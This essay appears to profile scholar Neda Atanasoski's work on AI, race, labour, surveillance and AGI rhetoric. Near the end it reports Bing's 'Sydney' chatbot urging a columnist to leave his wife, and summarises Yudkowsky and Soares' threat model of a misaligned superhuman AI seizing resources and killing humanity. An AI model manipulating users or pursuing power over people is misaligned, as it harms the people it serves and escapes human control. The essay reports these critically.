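Many critics of AI concentrate on bias. Their usual example is facial recognition, which has been less accurate on Black and brown faces, partly because developers trained it mostly on images of white men. Atanasoski accepts this finding but doubts that correcting the bias would solve the problem, because more accurate facial recognition would give the police a better tool for watching people they already watch too closely.

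This is a good argument against treating accuracy as the only test, but a weaker one for ignoring accuracy. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match, and a more accurate system might have spared him. Atanasoski told Weiss that reducing bias and hiring more women and people of colour as engineers are important, but changing the economic system behind the technology is much harder.

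She and Vora titled the book's epilogue "On Technoliberal Desire, Or Why There Is No Such Thing as a Feminist AI". She told Mackereth that the title came out of a conversation with Vora about why people want one, and that they meant it "as a provocation". A feminist AI might be a chatbot that doesn't repeat its users' sexist remarks, or any program that a feminist wrote. She doubts that either would be enough while companies build software for profit.

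She also questions the word "intelligence". Researchers once treated chess as the height of what an AI could do, and she connects this to an older habit of treating intelligence as the property of educated white men. She wants people to think of intelligence as a way of relating to others. She said most feminist work on technology that she had seen was "just corrective". Her explanation is more cautious than the title because it leaves open what a feminist AI might be under different conditions.

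### Sex robots and killer robots

In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* (2020), Atanasoski and Vora turned to sex, another kind of work that people imagine giving to machines. They argue that although sex with a robot can't produce a child, it preserves the traditional family's expectations, because designers are making passive female machines for men. One prototype, Samantha, had "family", "romantic" and "sexy" modes.

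They make a similar argument about proposals to send self-copying robots to prepare Mars for settlers. They trace the technical idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself and give the copy the same instructions. They argue that such robots would reproduce colonialism. They acknowledge that nobody lives on Mars, but reply that colonists have always liked to describe land as empty. But Mars really is empty, so settlers there would not be taking anyone's home.

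The killer robots in the title come from films and television. In the series *Humans*, a robot called Niska works in a brothel, kills a customer who asks her to act young and frightened, and later gives herself up. Before a court can try her, she must pass tests to show that she has feelings and counts as a person. Atanasoski and Vora object that stories like this reduce freedom to one individual earning rights. They say a strike or a revolution would threaten the system that made her property.

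Atanasoski nevertheless criticises the campaign to ban real sex robots. Campaigners say that the machines turn women into "programmable property". She thinks they are borrowing the history of slavery on behalf of women in general, and she objects to how the campaign singles out Japan, China and other Asian countries.

### How readers received the book

Reviews of *Surrogate Humanity* were mostly favourable. Schnepf called its range of machines "staggering" and considered it a strength that each one supports the theory. This could also be a weakness, because Amazon's Alexa, military drones and sex robots have little in common, and a theory that fits all of them so easily may not rule much out.

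The publisher's page for *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) quotes more than a dozen readers, nearly all of them admiring. The first is Lisa Lowe, Atanasoski's doctoral adviser, who edits the book's series with Jack Halberstam, another member of the doctoral committee. Danya Glabau, in *BioSocieties*, called the book "provocative" but also "a rapid tour" of six settings. Chad Wilson, in the *Journal of American Culture*, noted that each chapter ends with a brief look at technology that resists the problems the chapter describes, and wanted to hear more about that resistance. Kang (2022), in a review essay also titled *Surrogate Humanity*, discussed the subject through contemporary art.

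Some of the harder questions came up when Vora spoke with a reading group in February 2021, according to the University of Cambridge's *Surrogate Humanity* (2021). Sarah Dillon asked how effective critique is, and whether the book's account of race applies around the world. Jenny Carla Moran raised the problems of analysing an object as an "Other", a term for people a society treats as outsiders. Comparing robots with slaves reveals a lot about what people want from a servant, but enslaved people suffered, and there is no reason to think that a robot vacuum cleaner does.

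## What has she done and argued at Maryland?

In 2024, while chairing the Harriet Tubman Department, Atanasoski also became the first associate director of education at AIM, the university's AI institute. The university founded AIM that spring to bring together people who study AI in different departments. The institute supports research and helps plan courses and degrees, which the university's colleges teach. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist who works on language, directs the institute. AIM's core areas are accessibility, sustainability, social justice and learning, according to the University of Maryland's *Faculty expansion is one of the largest in university history*.

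### Two degrees in AI

When Weiss interviewed Atanasoski in May 2024, the university expected to open a Bachelor of Arts in AI in autumn 2025 and a Bachelor of Science soon afterwards. Both took longer, and the University of Maryland (2026) did not send its proposal for the BA to the state's higher education commission until March 2026. The BA opened that autumn, and the BS is due to follow in autumn 2027, as Maryland Today (2026), the university's news service, reported in June.

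The BA in "human-centered" AI is open to students with no background in computing. They take sixteen courses, according to the University of Maryland's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Major*. Six are technical, including two in programming and one in machine learning. Three cover ethics and society: AI and Ethics, Designing Fair Systems, and Gender, Race and Computing, which Atanasoski's department offers. Students take another six in a specialisation, such as the arts, or law and policy, and finish with a seminar or an internship.

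The BS requires much more mathematics, including calculus, linear algebra and algorithms, according to the University of Maryland's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its students must also take the courses on ethics and fair systems. But Gender, Race and Computing is an elective in a specialisation on AI and society, so the students most likely to build AI systems can graduate without it. Students who specialise in accessibility must take her department's introduction to disability studies.

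It is hard to tell how much of either curriculum is Atanasoski's own work. Maryland's philosophy department runs the BA, which Eric Pacuit directs, and the proposal does not list her as a regular teacher. Her job was to coordinate, and she said in June 2026 that building connections across the campus had been exciting.

The university budgeted for about 250 full-time and 15 part-time students in the BA's first year. It also predicted 50 to 70 graduates a year in the long run, so 250 seems more like the size of a full programme than of a first intake. Maryland Today gave no enrolment figure when it listed the degree among the new programmes in September 2026.

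Some computer scientists doubt that AI should be a major. Lisa Meeden, who has studied robot learning for thirty years at Swarthmore College, told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that students would do better to major in computer science and take classes in AI. She worried that they would learn to use the newest tool without understanding the theory behind it. This worry hardly applies to the BS, but it is reasonable for the BA. BA students learn to program, but the only mathematics course the degree specifies is precalculus.

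Atanasoski said in 2026 that the degrees would help students "build AI that uplifts people and society". Seven years earlier, she and Vora had written that there was no such thing as a feminist AI. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was mainly about software that companies build for profit. But the jobs the university had in mind for BA graduates include AI ethics consultant and compliance analyst. People in those jobs often check products for bias on a company's behalf, which is close to the "corrective" work that she had told Mackereth did not go far enough.

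### What the humanities can add

Atanasoski told Weiss that the humanities matter to AI because people have to imagine a different world before they can make one. She also saw opportunities inside the industry, where large technology companies employ feminist researchers and Google has hosted artists in residence. But that route has limits. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her.

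Her main example of what better engineering can't fix was the making of ChatGPT, in which making the chatbot more pleasant for users meant giving other people a horrible job. Chatbots learn from text on the internet, which includes a lot of abuse, and OpenAI wanted a filter that could recognise it. To train the filter, people had to read and label abusive passages, some of which described torture and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI used a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023.

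Atanasoski blames an economic system built on profit, but a rule about contractors' wages could have helped the Kenyan workers a great deal without changing that system. Perrigo reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the workers received.

Atanasoski thinks students and teachers should use generative AI (programs that produce text or images) because it is "here to stay". She would judge a technology by the relations it encourages among people and with the planet, rather than calling it good or bad in itself. If people dislike those relations, they can change how they use the technology or try to redirect it. For instance, a teacher might ask whether students who draft essays with a chatbot have stopped reading each other's drafts.

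This is sensible advice, but the same chatbot may both help a shy student who never asks questions in class and give that student one more reason not to speak to anyone. Looking at relations reveals both effects, but it doesn't show which should matter more in hard cases like this.

### What makes a technology creepy?

*Technocreep and the Politics of Things Not Seen* (Atanasoski and Parvin, 2025) examines technologies that people find creepy through this interest in relations. Nassim Parvin, a designer at the University of Washington, moved to the United States from Iran in 2001. She had seen satellite television and the internet help Iranians get around censorship, and later realised that the same media could also be used for surveillance and misinformation.

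Atanasoski and Nassim Parvin began by studying "smart" devices and what their makers meant by intelligence. Then the COVID-19 pandemic kept people at home with these devices, and journalists began publishing lists of the creepiest technologies. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Rethinking Creepy Technology with Nassim Parvin and Neda Atanasoski* (2025), the editors recalled that none of the lists defined "creepy".

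"Creep" has several meanings in their work. It can mean unwanted attention, as from a man in a bar who ignores signs that he isn't welcome. It can also mean slow growth, like a vine's, a sense Parvin likes because social movements can grow that way. People also use "creepy" to dismiss whatever falls outside the norm, including a person with an unusual face.

The editors also follow the idea of slow growth by looking for the history behind devices that seem new. One of their subjects is smart dust, tiny wireless sensors that American researchers developed with military money in the 1990s. Parvin connects it to the British Empire's ambition to rule territory on which the sun never set. Another subject is Porkfolio, an internet-connected piggy bank that let parents monitor a child's savings. Atanasoski and Parvin deliberately chose some obsolete products. Atanasoski said scholars of technology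 fear their work will go out of date as soon as they publish it, and she thinks tracing a product's history avoids the problem.

The book mixes essays with art. Iván Chaar López writes about technology and opposition to immigration, Tamara Kneese about pregnancy apps, and Jennifer Hamilton about Alexa and disability. Hayri Dortdivanlioglu, one of the artists, reflects on a home camera that glitched and showed a cat asleep in its usual place three days after it had died, an image that is creepy for reasons that have little to do with spying.

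The editors also asked Google's Deep Dream, an image generator, for a picture of creepy technology. They expected killer robots and got vines climbing towers at sunset. Atanasoski couldn't reproduce the result and didn't know which images it was based on, so it illustrates their idea better than it supports it.

### Why privacy is not enough

In the interview, Atanasoski mainly questions whether privacy is the best that people can hope for. If creepy technology watches people who can't look back, good technology would seem to respect their privacy. Companies have noticed this, and Apple now advertises privacy as a human right. Atanasoski argues that privacy at home is about deciding who belongs inside and who doesn't, and that a politics of being left alone gives people little reason to act together.

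She adds that the right to privacy in American law has a racial history. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made the case for it in 1890, when cameras had become fast enough to photograph people without their consent. Atanasoski says they were worried about pictures of white women in the newspapers. One of their examples fits this account. The actress Marion Manola had gone to court over a photograph of her on stage in tights.

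But the origin of a right doesn't determine what it is good for now. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its list of members, who could have lost their jobs or been attacked. The court was protecting the privacy of a group of mostly Black activists so that they could keep organising, which is close to the opposite of wanting to be left alone. KPFA's notice for *Technocreep*, a radio interview with the editors, attributes a more modest and much more defensible claim to them, that asserting privacy rights is not the only answer to surveillance technology.

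One of Atanasoski's own examples supports it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that gig workers in Venezuela had posted pictures on social media that they had received to label. The pictures came from test versions of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, and some showed a woman on the toilet. A stricter privacy policy might have prevented the leak, but customers would not have learned from it that people were doing this work, or what they earned.

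Cherry Home, a monitoring system, is the best case for looking beyond privacy. Atanasoski and Parvin were already studying it when Atanasoski spoke to Mackereth in 2021. It maps a room, recognises the people in it, works out what they are doing, and sends an alert if someone falls or cries. Critics called it creepy. Keeping the images inside the house would stop anyone at the company from seeing them, but an old woman who lives alone would still be alone, and her daughter would still be watching a phone for alerts because she couldn't afford a carer.

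Atanasoski argues that such products fill a gap left by cuts to American social services, and that selling them as help keeps people from talking about the gap. She adds that the system is expensive, so the families with the least care can't buy it. But missing services can't be the whole explanation, because care workers in Sweden and Norway, where taxes pay for most elder care, also use cameras to check on people at night. A family that needs help now may reasonably want both the alert and a better care system.

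One of Atanasoski's examples is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing. When Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, tested it in February 2023, it called itself Sydney and urged him to leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help with buying a rake. Atanasoski points out that women regularly get unwanted attention like this, while for a man it was strange enough to be news. She also argues that Roose's request returned the chatbot to the role people expect of a machine, which is to serve without speaking back, and that calling the chatbot creepy meant nobody had to question that role.

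This is a perceptive reading of the column, but the chatbot's behavior was also alarming because Microsoft had released it to the public without knowing what it would do. The company had not intended that behavior and responded by limiting the length of conversations.

The publisher's page for *Technocreep* quotes praise from two scholars, chosen to help sell the book. Felicity Schaeffer, Atanasoski's former colleague and co-author, praises the collection for exposing the limits of the usual liberal defence of privacy. Anne Pollock, who has written about racism and health in the United States, says it avoids "easy denunciations".

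Parvin said in the interview that when people believe a technology has already arrived and they can do nothing about it, they leave it room to creep further. This is somewhat at odds with Atanasoski's advice to students. Atanasoski had said a year earlier that generative AI was here to stay, but also that people could redirect it, so she wasn't advising them to give up. Still, a university that teaches every student to work with AI makes it harder to refuse.

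### The lectures on artificial general intelligence

In 2025 Atanasoski turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. She was a visiting professor at the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought in June and July 2024 and in July and August 2025, according to the university. Her lecture there, "AI Between Annihilation and Life", probably took place during the second visit, because she presented *Technocreep* as a new book at the same conference. She also gave a keynote on the same theme at a conference in Vienna on 19 November 2025, according to the Universität für angewandte Kunst Wien's *Critical AI*.

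The Bonn lecture appears in the Center for Science and Thought's *Video archive*. The abstracts seem to be the only written record of the two talks. They are nearly identical, but the Vienna abstract drops a passage on the history of the atomic bomb and adds gender to the argument. Both abstracts give her conclusions but little of her evidence.

She compares two seemingly opposite ways of talking about AGI. One presents it as a "New Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The other treats AI as an expansion of what counts as life. She names nobody in the abstracts, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life has always been a kind of computation and that AI continues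 its evolution.

Atanasoski argues that both stories obscure exploitation, strengthen the people who already have power, and perpetuate "racial capitalist and colonial relations". Her idea of racial capitalism by then extended beyond American history. According to the University of Maryland, she and Rana Jaleel, a scholar at the University of California, Davis, argued in an article that other scholars wrongly leave Ottoman slavery out of the origins of racial capitalism.

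The history of the Manhattan Project supports her argument well. The government took farms and homes at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and Hanford is still badly contaminated. She says that the AI industry is now reusing existing infrastructure and adding to energy use. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose Oak Ridge and three other nuclear sites for AI data centres. A case in Memphis supports her argument about race even better. Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre there with gas turbines, close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had polluted air, and residents and the NAACP objected.

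Her criticism of the "life" story is harder to assess. Whether Agüera y Arcas is right about computation doesn't depend on what a data centre does to its neighbours. Perhaps she means that if people think of AI as something that grows, its expansion will seem natural, even though companies and governments decide to pay for it. Her own work shows that she doesn't object to imagining new forms of life. She and Schaeffer made *Fungal Futures*, a set of journal entries by a fictional astrobiologist who programs fungi in the hope of making Mars habitable.

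The Manhattan Project comparison also combines two different fears. Atanasoski says that "geopolitical competition and fears of annihilation" drive the comparison. People who want a national AGI programme are mostly afraid that China will build AGI first, while many of those who fear that AI itself could destroy humanity don't want anyone to build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have researched this danger for many years, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers don't design a modern AI's goals. They adjust a huge set of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what it will end up pursuing. Sydney was a mild early example of a system behaving as nobody intended. If a system became much more capable than people and had even slightly wrong goals, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would take the resources it needed and that humanity would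 die as a side effect. They want an international agreement to stop the race.

On this view, who gains from AGI and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. A solar-powered cooperative owned by Kenyan data workers would face the same problem as OpenAI if it trained a superhuman system by the same methods. The danger could be real even if talk of annihilation suits powerful companies, just as an enemy could be coming even if the arms industry benefits from a war scare.

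Neither of Atanasoski's abstracts contains an answer to this. She could accept the danger and still object that focusing on it draws attention from people AI is harming now. She could also argue that the two questions are connected in practice, because companies competing for profit and governments competing for supremacy have reasons to release systems before anyone understands them. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with her about the race but would not expect a fairer economy to make a superhuman AI safe.
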